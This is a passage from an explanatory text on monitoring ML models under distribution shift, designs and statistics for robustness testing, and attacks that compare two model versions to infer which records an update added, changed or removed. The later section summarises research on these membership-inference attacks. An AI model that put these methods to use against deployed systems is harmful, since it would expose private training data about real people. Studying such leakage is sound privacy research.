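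But a harmful change can be hard to detect. Suppose a payment fault causes 2% of customers to ask about a double charge, and the support assistant gives all of them the wrong answer. In a sample of 100 messages, only about two will concern the fault. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the images, tests of model outputs on 100 images detected 25% of shifts, compared with 64% when they altered every image.

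*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to ignore harmless changes in inputs. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale detects a shift, the monitor starts giving old cases importance weights so that they resemble the new inputs. The error martingale then raises an alarm only if the errors are still unusual after this weighting. If both martingales detect a change, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct by weighting. If only the error martingale does, the relationship between inputs and answers has probably changed.

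On medical spending data, a standard martingale raised an alarm over a shift that didn't reduce reliability, but the weighted one didn't raise an alarm. On three datasets with harmful concept shifts, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. But the error martingale needs labels soon after each prediction, so the lender in the earlier example can't use it.

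*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces labels for new cases with a second model, trained on old labelled cases to predict where the main model makes large errors. The monitor tracks the share of new cases that the second model flags and raises an alarm when that share is clearly higher than before. The second model can be fairly inaccurate as long as it usually ranks high-error cases above low-error ones.

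The test used models trained to predict income from 2014 census data for individual US states, then applied to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1%. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with small errors don't become more likely to be flagged. The method can also miss new kinds of error, because the second model was trained only on old ones.

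### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A monitoring team may want an estimate of accuracy as well as an alarm. Most classifiers give a probability, or confidence, for their chosen answer. If a model is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on old data is often miscalibrated on new data, so its average confidence can be a very poor estimate of its accuracy.

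*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 old test cases right. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 62%. If only 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed 62%, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but the estimate is accurate only if the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift.

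Across a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found a similar advantage on one set of artificially altered heart images, where the estimate from average confidence was off by about 15 percentage points and the estimate from the threshold method by about 3.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

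Engineers can train two models on the same data and measure their churn, the share of new inputs on which they disagree. If each input has only one correct answer, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their churn. For example, 20% churn means an average error rate of at least 10%. This lower limit holds for any shift in the data, but churn doesn't give an upper limit because both models can make the same mistake.

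Researchers have to make more assumptions to estimate accuracy from disagreement. One approach treats the disagreement rate as the error rate, which works if the models' combined predictions are calibrated on the new data. Garg and colleagues note that they often aren't.

The comparison may be more informative if the other model has different training data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then measures how closely the deployed model agrees with the combined predictions. It reports consistent improvements over methods that use only the deployed model's outputs. The estimate still fails if both models make the same error, such as stating a law that has since changed.

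### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose the support assistant is 90% accurate until the company extends its return period, which turns 8% of its answers from right to wrong, as in the earlier example. Accuracy falls to 82%, but the customers' questions, the assistant's answers and its confidence all stay the same.

A method without labels receives the same data whether or not the policy has changed, so it must give the same estimate in both cases. The correct figure is 82% if the policy has changed and 90% if it hasn't, so choosing either one risks an error of 8 points. The best compromise, 86%, is always wrong by 4 points. Collecting a million more messages or using a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the messages don't show whether the policy has changed. The company could learn that from its own policy team.

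Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs cannot determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without an assumption that fixes p(y|x), the new relationship between inputs and answers. Knowing that relationship is enough to build the best possible classifier, so in this sense estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the original task.

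The problem remains even when the inputs visibly change. Return to the mailbox in which "charged" appears in half of refund requests and 5% of other messages, and refund requests make up 10% of the mail. The word appears in 9.5% of all messages. A simple classifier that labels every message containing it as a refund request is 90.5% accurate. One month, the share of messages with the word rises to 18.5%. There are at least two possible explanations:

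| Explanation | What stays the same | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: refund requests have risen to 30% of mail | How often each type of message contains "charged" | 81.5% |
| Covariate shift: more customers use the word | The chance that a message with or without the word is a refund request | 86.7% |

The classifier's only input is whether the word is present, so its inputs and outputs are the same under both explanations. Engineers can correctly estimate its accuracy only if they know which explanation is right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift.

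A system can return several possible answers instead of choosing one. But Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that if these lists of answers have to be reliable under every relationship the unlabelled data allows, they must be longer than necessary under at least one of them.

### What a small labelled sample adds

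Checking a random sample of recent cases solves this problem, because the sample reflects the new relationship between questions and answers. If staff check 100 of the assistant's answers after the policy change and find that 82 are right, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the drop from 90% is barely detectable. With 400 answers and the same accuracy, the margin is about 4 points and the drop is clear. This method requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the sample must be random and the checks must be correct.

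Overall accuracy can hide failures in rare categories, and checking those categories takes more labels. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels a system needs to return useful lists of possible answers. With ten categories, it needs at least 57 labelled cases from each for its lists to include the right answer at least 90% of the time in every category, with 95% confidence. If one category makes up 1% of messages, staff would have to go through about 5,700 random messages to find 57 cases of it.

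Staff may need fewer labels if they check the most unusual cases first. Rabanser and colleagues labelled the images that a domain classifier most confidently identified as new, and could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones with a small fraction of the labels. But this method targets changes in inputs, so it doesn't help find the affected questions when only the return policy has changed.

A team can also combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. For example, a language model might label 88% of 10,000 recent answers as correct. Staff check a random 200 of the 10,000 and label 80% as correct, while the model labels 87% of the same 200 as correct. The model's estimate is therefore about 7 points too high, and subtracting this from 88% gives 81%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, works even after a concept shift because the correction comes from recent human labels.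 The more closely the automatic labels match the human ones, the more precise the estimate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that adds a sequential alarm, so a team can check the estimate after every batch. With the same number of human labels and the same limit on false alarms, it can detect a problem sooner than a monitor that uses only the human labels.

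## How to test for loss of robustness

When testers have correct answers for both old and new data, they can measure a loss of accuracy directly. They still have to decide what to compare with what. Four designs are common:

| Design | Data needed | Comparison | Usual measure | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on earlier data, test on later | Dated, labelled records | Unseen records from the training period against later ones | Drop for each year of gap | Later cases may be harder for any model |
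| Hold out a source | Labelled records from several sources | Unseen records from known sources against a source left out of training | Average and worst source | A few sources are a poor guide to the next one |
| Apply a controlled change | Labelled cases and a way to alter them | The same cases before and after the change | Drop at each strength | Artificial changes may not resemble real ones |
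| Replay a past change | Archived data, models and settings | The old system before and after a real event | Size of the drop and time to recover | Hindsight can leak in, and the next change may be different |

### Training on earlier data and testing on later data

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, divided datasets into periods, trained a model on everything up to each period, and tested it on all the periods, using held-out records for those in the training data. One dataset had 37,921 American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the task was to label students as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, were about 93% accurate on portraits from the end of their training period and 79% accurate on later ones. A small network with no built-in knowledge of image structure fell from 69% to 62%, which was half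 as many points, but it was still much less accurate on the later portraits.

The later portraits may also be harder to classify. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) found that the two groups overlapped more in later decades, so even an up-to-date model might make more mistakes.

Scores can rise or fall as the test material becomes more recent. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two GPT-5.6 models on questions with known dates. On more recent material, the models did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. Averaging all the years together hides such trends. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting a model's next yearly score from its latest one, rather than from the average of all past years, cut the average error by about a third.

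### Holding out a whole source

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 cases from three centres. A model was 93.0% accurate when the training and test sets both included cases from all three centres. When each centre was held out in turn, accuracy fell to 76.7% overall, with 89%, 80% and 61% at the individual centres. In the mixed test, a model can use hospital-specific shortcuts like those in the pneumonia example.

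Three centres are too few to predict performance at a fourth. If they were a random sample of all centres, a 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy would run from about 41% to 100%. Testing more patients at the same three centres would barely narrow it.

At the Boston hospital described earlier, grouping the old and new codes recovered most of the lost performance, but matching definitions across datasets doesn't always work. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a systolic blood pressure model on a second hospital database, using only features defined identically in both. The model's R², the share of variation in blood pressure it explains, fell from 0.214 to −0.115. A negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

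*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) held out each of five hospitals in turn and scored patients by how closely they resembled the training patients. This helps testers distinguish a hospital with unfamiliar patients from one where the model fails even on patients like those in the training data.

### Applying a controlled change

Testers can also alter the inputs and increase the change step by step. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 image classifiers on the results. The ranking of the classifiers depended on both the kind of change and its strength. The researchers also recorded the strength at which a classifier first got each image wrong, which shows whether the classifier fails gradually or suddenly.

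A strong change can alter the right answer. If snow completely covers a car, a classifier that doesn't report a car hasn't made a mistake. Dünkel and colleagues' filter removed 88% of the generated images that no longer showed the intended object, along with 12% of the good ones. An earlier filter removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of the good images it removed were hard to classify, so the classifiers' loss of accuracy looked smaller than it was. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of robot control systems, researchers reviewed 1,648 altered tasks six times to make sure each was still possible.

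The timing of a change matters too. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a system called LingBot-VA succeeded 6% of the time when the camera changed before the task began, and 61% when it changed partway through. Success on standard tasks didn't reliably predict success under changes. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on standard tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often when conditions changed during a task (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

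It is less clear whether artificial changes predict the effect of natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reached a more positive conclusion for models that label the parts of a road scene. The correlation between models' average scores on 15 artificial changes and their scores on real photographs in bad conditions was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 when extra brightness stood in for night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

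Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first subtracted the performance that a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. A generally better model tends to score well on both kinds of image, so a high correlation between raw scores can help a team choose a model without showing that any model has become more robust. Controlled changes are good for finding weaknesses, but testers need some real examples to check that the artificial changes are realistic.

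### Replaying a past change

A company that keeps its old data and models can rerun a past change. For the support assistant, testers could restore the model, documents and settings from the day before the return policy changed, then feed in the questions and document updates in their original order. They would measure how far accuracy fell and how long it took to recover. Nestor and colleagues ran similar tests across the change of hospital software.

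The main danger is hindsight. If testers use a current language model to replay an event from 2024, its training data may include the outcome. Settings that engineers chose after the event cause the same problem. Some of Holzinger and Colletti's portrait models also benefited from hindsight because they used image encoders trained on modern photographs, so nobody in 1950 could have built a version trained on portraits up to that year.

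A single replay also covers only one event. Thomas and colleagues repeated their test for many past months and years, each time predicting a model's next score from earlier scores alone. Finance researchers call this backtesting. The repeated tests give more evidence, although results from neighbouring periods are not independent.

### Three ways to measure the loss

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on the original data minus accuracy on the new data. Taori and colleagues show why this is not enough with an example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data.

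Testers can also compare a model with a reference. Taori and colleagues fit a curve to ordinary models to estimate the new accuracy that usually goes with each level of old accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual new accuracy and this estimate:

effective robustness = new accuracy − expected new accuracy, given old accuracy

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on old data get 68% on new data, and those with 90% get 78%. The first model's effective robustness is +7 points and the second's is −2. A company choosing between them for the new data would still prefer the second. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method makes models more robust, and Taori and colleagues recommend checking that the method also raises accuracy on the new data. The measure also depends on the fitted curve, and Salaudeen and colleagues found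 that the curve doesn't hold for every group of cases.

The last measure is accuracy on the worst subgroup. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of toxic online comments in *WILDS*, a collection of tests based on real shifts in data. The classifier was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% on its worst group. The groups were based on the demographic identities that the comments mentioned.

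With many small groups, one will score badly by luck. If a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups and testers check 50 cases per group, the lowest score will typically be about 82%. Testers should therefore report a confidence interval for each group and set a minimum group size. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) allows both. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) has experts choose the minimum group size and the smallest drop that matters before they see the results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons.

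### Quality and stability in ControlledShifts

*ControlledShifts*, an August 2026 test of models that predict road users' movements, scores accuracy and robustness separately. Navarro and colleagues split about 45,000 driving scenes in three ways, each time holding back about 15% for testing. Depending on the split, the held-out scenes had the most irrelevant road users (whom the researchers then removed), the highest safety-risk scores, or unusual road layouts.

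For each of five error measures, they divide a reference model's error by the tested model's error. They do this for both familiar and held-out scenes:

score = average over error measures of √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-out scenes)

A score above 1 means lower error than the reference. For quality, the reference is a simple model that uses only the vehicle's own past movement. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split.

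For example, one error measure is the distance between a vehicle's actual final position and the closest of six predictions. In the test with irrelevant road users, the Wayformer model had an error of 2.43 metres on familiar scenes and 2.94 on held-out ones, compared with 11.36 and 12.76 for the simple model. Dividing the simple model's errors by Wayformer's gives ratios of 4.68 and 4.33, which give 4.5 for quality. With a random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres. Dividing these by its errors in the test with irrelevant road users gives ratios of 0.95 and 0.79, which give 0.87 for stability.

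The table shows each model's average over all five error measures and all three shifts.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The simple model is the most stable but by far the worst at prediction. Its accuracy dropped the least because it was already low, so a team that chose the model with the smallest drop would choose the worst predictor.

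Collisions show the same problem. On the high-risk scenes, the share of AutoBot's predictions that led to a collision rose from 2.2% to 3.2%, an increase of almost half. Wayformer's share rose by about a quarter, from 5.2% to 6.6%, but was about twice as high as AutoBot's.

The stability score doesn't fully separate a model's robustness from the difficulty of the test scenes. The held-out road layouts were mostly long, straight roads, and the simple model's final-position error was 7.7 metres on them, compared with 10.7 metres on a random sample of scenes. Its stability score was 1.19, probably because the held-out scenes were easier. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split. Without repeat runs as a no-change control, small differences such as 0.97 against 0.99 could be due to chance.

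### Harder data or a poor fit?

To separate these two causes, testers can train a second model on the new data. Suppose the old model scores 90% on old data and 82% on new data, and a model trained on new data scores 86% on the same new test cases. The drop of 8 points then splits in two:

90 − 82 = (90 − 86) + (86 − 82)

The first 4 points reflect the difficulty of the new data, because even a model built for it scores 86%. The other 4 reflect a mismatch between the old model and the new data, and retraining could recover them.

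This assumes that the new model suits the new data as well as the old model suited the old data. The two models need the same design, equally careful tuning and similar amounts of training data. Suppose the new model was trained on fewer records than the old one and would have reached 88% with the same number. The correct split would then be 2 points of difficulty and 6 of mismatch. The labels in both test sets must also be equally accurate, and neither model can have trained on its test cases. All three scores come from samples, so a 4-point difference may be partly due to chance.

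Iovine and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. Here the ratio is 82/86, or 0.95, so the old model keeps 95% of the accuracy of a retrained model. Thomas and colleagues subtract, as in the example. They trained a separate language model on each year of web text and compared each model's loss with that of a model trained on the test year. The gap grew with the years between training and test data, and it was larger when the training data was older than the test data than when it was newer.

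There are often too few new labelled records to train a comparable model on them alone, so Koh and colleagues replace part of the old training data with new data. In one test, a model scored 49.6% at finding heads of wheat in photographs from regions that weren't in its training data. A model trained on a mixture of old and new data scored 63.3% on the same regions. The mixed model has to fit both kinds of data, so the mismatch between them probably lowers the first model's score by at least the 13.7-point difference.

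Testers may also want to know what caused a drop in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop into three parts by comparing the kinds of case that are common in both the old and new datasets: familiar but difficult cases becoming more frequent, changes in the right answers to familiar cases, and poor performance on unfamiliar cases. Reweighting the old records may help when difficult cases become more frequent, but changed answers usually call for new labels or new features, and unfamiliar cases for more examples of them. The method needs labels from both datasets and enough overlap between them. If almost every new case is unfamiliar, it can't show whether the right answers have changed.

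### How many test cases are enough?

For two independent test sets of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of cases in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning the test will detect a real drop of this size 80% of the time. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031/0.0009, or about 1,770 cases in each set. Detecting a fall to 85% takes only about 680 cases in each set, but detecting a fall to 89% takes almost 15,000.

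Comparing two models on the same cases can require far fewer. With separate test sets, one set may contain more hard cases by luck. With a shared set, both models face the same hard cases, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The approximate number of cases is:

n = 7.85 × (share of cases where exactly one model is right) / (difference in accuracy)²

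Suppose the new model gets 5% of cases wrong that the old model got right, and 2% right that the old model got wrong, so accuracy falls by 3 points. Exactly one model is right on 7% of cases, so testers need about 610 cases. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 20% of cases, and testers would need about 1,780. That is no fewer than before, but they would need only one labelled set instead of two.

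A controlled change also lets testers use fewer cases to test a single model, because they can compare its answers on each original case and the altered version. A time test uses different old and new cases, so testers need the formula for independent sets.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If each customer contributes 20 messages and the correlation between results for the same customer is 0.1, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. The test then needs about 5,100 cases instead of 1,770.

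### Errors in the test set

Label errors can look like a loss of robustness. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy on both old and new data, but 5% of the new labels are wrong. The measured accuracy on the new data will be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. Before testers conclude that accuracy fell by 4 points, they should recheck a random sample of labels from both sets, including labels for answers marked as correct. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes would bias the accuracy estimate upwards.

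How researchers choose test cases can have a similar effect. Models lost 11.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-v2, the new ImageNet images from 2019. The collectors had tried to match these to the original test images by how often people agreed that an image fitted its label. But they had a limited number of judgements per image, so some ambiguous images scored high by luck and entered the new set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured agreement again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

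Copies of training records in the old test set usually make its score too high, as leaked test questions do. If a fifth of the old test cases are copies and the model gets them all right, a true accuracy of 85% will appear as 88%, and accuracy will seem to drop by 3 points on a clean new test set. Copies in the new test set can raise the new score and hide a real loss.

Several records may come from the same person, so removing exact copies is not enough to separate the training and test sets. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting test that used census workers' writing for training and high-school students' writing for testing. Yann LeCun rearranged the data to create MNIST, so that each set included writers from both groups but no individual writer appeared in both sets. Testers who want to measure the effect of shifting from one group to the other would also keep the groups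 separate.

Information can also leak through data preparation. If engineers fill in missing values using an average from the whole dataset, the test records influence the training data. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) avoids this by calculating every fill-in value from the training records alone. However, its test labels had been visible during earlier development, so the paper treats its results as internal estimates. Confirming them would require freezing the whole procedure and applying it once to data from a new hospital or a later period.

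## How comparing model versions exposes the records in an update

Suppose a company publishes its average salary every month. In March, its 999 employees earn an average of 50,000. In April it has 1,000 employees, and the average is 50,050. Total pay has risen from 999 × 50,000 = 49,950,000 to 1,000 × 50,050 = 50,050,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new employee earns the difference, 100,000, which neither average would reveal on its own.

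Comparing two versions of a machine-learning model can expose the records in an update in a similar way, although it usually gives a better guess about them rather than an exact answer.

### Recovering the average of a batch

When several records arrive together, the same subtraction gives the average of the batch. If μ₀ is the mean of the first n − t records and μ₁ is the mean of all n, then:

mean of the last t records = [nμ₁ − (n − t)μ₀] / t

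The averages of many attributes across ten people can reveal whether a particular person is among the ten, even though their average salary alone can't. Most records have many attributes, and each person pulls every average slightly toward their own value. An attacker who already knows a person's record can add up these small pulls. Jagielski and colleagues show that this works well when there are many more attributes than records in the average.

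Suppose each record has 1,000 independent attributes. In an average of 100,000 records, one member's total effect is only about a tenth of the typical random variation, and an attacker would guess membership correctly about 52% of the time. If ten of the records arrived in the latest update, the attacker can work out the average of those ten alone. One member's total effect on that average is about ten times the random variation, so the attacker would almost never be wrong.

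*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies a running average published after every batch of data. It proves that the best possible test of whether a record was included needs only the averages from just before and just after the record's batch arrived. The test's strength depends on the size of the batch and how unusual the record is, but not on how many batches follow. An attacker who has only the latest average does worse over time, because new data dilutes the record's effect. The proof assumes normally distributed data and an attacker who knows when the record may have arrived, for example from the date a customer subscribed.

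### Comparing a model's loss on a record

An attacker can calculate a classifier's loss on a record from the probabilities it returns. The table shows what the losses might be for three customer messages before and after a monthly update.

| Message | Loss before | Loss after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common question, not in the update | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Unusual complaint, in the update | 2.00 | 1.20 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
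| Unusual complaint, not in the update | 2.10 | 2.00 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

An attacker who saw only the new model would pick the common question, because it has the lowest loss. Comparing the two versions points to the message that was in the update, because the old model's loss measures how difficult each message was beforehand. LiRA corrects for difficulty by training many extra models, but here the company has already supplied a comparison model, the old version.

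Jagielski and colleagues combine the two losses in two ways:

score difference = ℓ(new model) − ℓ(old model)

score ratio = [ℓ(new model) + c] / [ℓ(old model) + c]

The attacker guesses "member" when the result is low. The small constant c keeps the ratio stable when the old loss is close to zero.

Whether the ratio or the difference between the old and new losses works better as a score depends on how the model learns. In a simplified case, the model takes one training step of size η on a single new record. If the loss is the squared distance between the model and the record, the step multiplies that loss by (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, the loss always falls to 64% of its old value, so the ratio identifies the record perfectly. If the loss is the plain distance, it always falls by η, so the difference identifies the record perfectly. Real models are more complicated, and neither score was always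 better in experiments.

The old version may not help an attacker who has only a verdict of "member" or "non-member" for each version. The old model was trained on neither the records in the update nor the fresh records that serve as non-members, so the verdicts for the old model are the same on average for both groups. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, the attacker can do no better than follow the verdict for the new model.

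### Early attacks on updates

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct the data used to update a classifier. They sent the classifier the same 100 inputs before and after the update and recorded how its probabilities changed. They trained a neural network to infer information about the new data from such changes, using 10,000 updates to a model of their own. When the update was a single photograph from CIFAR-10, the network identified which of ten categories it belonged to 96% of the time. When the update had 100 photographs, the network identified the most common category only 29% of the time, nearly three times the rate of chance. The main tests assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had similar data.

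In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) searched for phrases whose words had become more probable after a language model was updated. They trained a model on Reddit comments, then retrained it after adding 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics to the data. When they searched for phrases starting with "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. The phrase was not among the top 10,000 results when they searched the new model alone.

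But some of the phrases that stood out, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", appeared nowhere in the messages. After training on many messages about the Middle East, a model will give a higher probability to other text on the subject. A rise in probability can therefore reveal the topic of an update without showing that a particular text was in it.

### A guessing game with two versions

Jagielski and colleagues extended the membership guessing game to updates. The referee updates the model with new records before flipping the coin, and the player guesses whether a record was in the update or is a fresh one from the same distribution. The player can query both versions of the model but doesn't know its architecture or parameters.

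The table shows the accuracy of loss-based attacks on four datasets when the update was further training on only the new records. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Dataset | Original records | New records | New version only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 1,000 | 10 | 53% | 68% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 25,000 | 250 | 53% | 61% | 65% |
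| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 25,000 | 250 | 51% | 56% | 57% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 25,000 | 10 | 50% | 63% | 63% |

Other attacks did better, including some that used LiRA scores instead of the plain loss. On FMNIST, the best attack using both versions was 79% accurate after an update with 10 new pictures, compared with 52% for the best attack using only the new version. With 320 new pictures, attack accuracy fell to 70%, probably because each picture had less influence on the model.

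Some guesses were much more reliable than these averages. When the attacker flagged only the 10% of candidates with the strongest scores, 90% of the flagged records were members on FMNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10, 83% on the film reviews and 70% on the shopping histories. At this setting, the attack found only 14% to 18% of the members.

The attacker chose the cut-off for these guesses using a group of candidates, half of which were members. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but accuracy was about the same when the attacker instead set the cut-off by simulating an update on a separate model.

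Leakage also depends on how engineers update the model. Training only on the new records usually leaked more than training on the old and new records together when the update was small, but often leaked less when the update was larger.

### Does a bigger shift expose more?

Companies often update a model because its data has shifted, which makes leakage harder to measure. If the non-members in the newsgroup experiment had come from the old Reddit comments, an attacker could have scored well just by recognising messages about the Middle East. Jagielski and colleagues avoid this by drawing members and non-members from the same shifted distribution. If 60% of the update comes from a new source, so do 60% of the non-members. Recognising the new source gives the attacker no advantage, so any success has to come from detecting the particular records in the update.

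The experiments covered two kinds of shift. For subpopulation shift, a model learned to tell animals from vehicles using 5,000 images, and an update added 50 more. In the hard version, the original images showed cats and aeroplanes and the new ones showed birds and cars. In the easy version, the original images showed cats and cars and the new ones showed dogs and trucks. For covariate shift, the categories stayed the same but the new images came from a different collection. The model started with 10,000 images, and the update added 1,000. The hard version started with CIFAR-10 images and added more difficult ones from ImageNet, and the easy version reversed the order.

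The table shows how accurate the score ratio was as a larger share of the update came from the new distribution. The last two rows come from a repeat of the subpopulation test with more categories and 900 new images.

| Shift | 20% new | 60% new | 100% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation, hard | 55.9% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Subpopulation, easy | 68.5% | 58.1% | 56.2% |
| Covariate, hard | 71.8% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
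| Covariate, easy | 61.4% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Larger subpopulation test, hard | 63.0% | 59.2% | 63.0% |
| Larger subpopulation test, easy | 64.3% | 58.7% | 62.5% |

In the first test, attack accuracy rose from 56% to 69% as the hard shift grew, but fell from 69% to 56% as the easy shift grew. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model trained only on cats and aeroplanes must change a lot to classify birds and cars. With only 50 new images, it fits the details of those images, and its loss on them falls much further than its loss on other birds and cars. A model that can already recognise trucks has less to learn from new truck images, so the update reveals less about them.

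The attack's accuracy on each kind of image supports this explanation. When 20% of the update came from the hard shift, the attack was 78% accurate on images of the new kind and 42% on the old kind. For the easy shift, the figures were closer, at 62% and 53%.

Other results fit less well. Even when only 20% of the images in each update were new, attack accuracy was 13 points higher for the easy shift than for the hard one. That gap is as large as the trends, so the choice of categories or chance may explain part of the pattern. The covariate shift tests and the larger subpopulation test also showed no consistent trend. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the attacks were already so successful that a bigger shift had little to add, but accuracies of around 60% left plenty of room to rise. Another possibility is that the model fits each image less closely when an update contains 900 or 1,000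 of them. A sharp shift can increase leakage, but the size of a shift alone doesn't predict how much an update will leak.

### Changed values in old records

Some updates correct existing records instead of adding new ones. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether an attacker who knows the rest of a person's record can work out the corrected value. The attacker tries every possible value and picks the one for which the model's confidence in the person's known label rose most after the update.

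In census data with five categories of marital status, this attack identified a change from married to divorced 32% of the time, compared with 12% for an attack on the new version alone. In loan records, the attacker chose among 51 values for the borrower's state. The attack succeeded 6% of the time when a borrower moved from California to New York, a common value in the data, and 65% of the time when the borrower moved to South Dakota, which accounts for 0.2% of the records. An attack on the new version alone never identified the right state.

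Having the old version didn't always help the attacker. For a change from married to separated, the attack that used only the new version did better than the one that used both (51% compared with 43%), apparently because it tended to guess rare values regardless of the record. The main tests told the attacker which record had changed, but when Hui and colleagues had the attacker find the changed records, it had limited success.

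### When a record entered and left

After several updates, an attacker may be able to work out both whether and when a record was added. The date can be sensitive, because when a patient joined a medical study may reveal when an illness began. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues correctly guessed whether and when an image was added 51% of the time with two updates and 38% with eight. Random guessing would have been right 25% and 6% of the time.

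That attack assumes that records are only ever added. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also allowed records to be removed and later added back. They updated language models 80 times and image classifiers 60 times, with each update typically adding and removing 1% of the training data or less. Of the records that were added or removed, between 31% and 55% were in the training data during at least two separate periods.

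The attacker queries every snapshot of the model and records its confidence in the right answer for the target record. Fu and colleagues noticed that this confidence quickly settles after a record is added but keeps fluctuating after it is removed. To learn these patterns, the attacker trains and updates a separate model on other data, where the date of every addition and removal is known. A neural network then labels each snapshot of the target model as an addition, a removal or no change, using the confidence scores from several snapshots on either side. Finally, a set of rules pairs additions with removals so that no removal comes before its addition.

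Success is measured by an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

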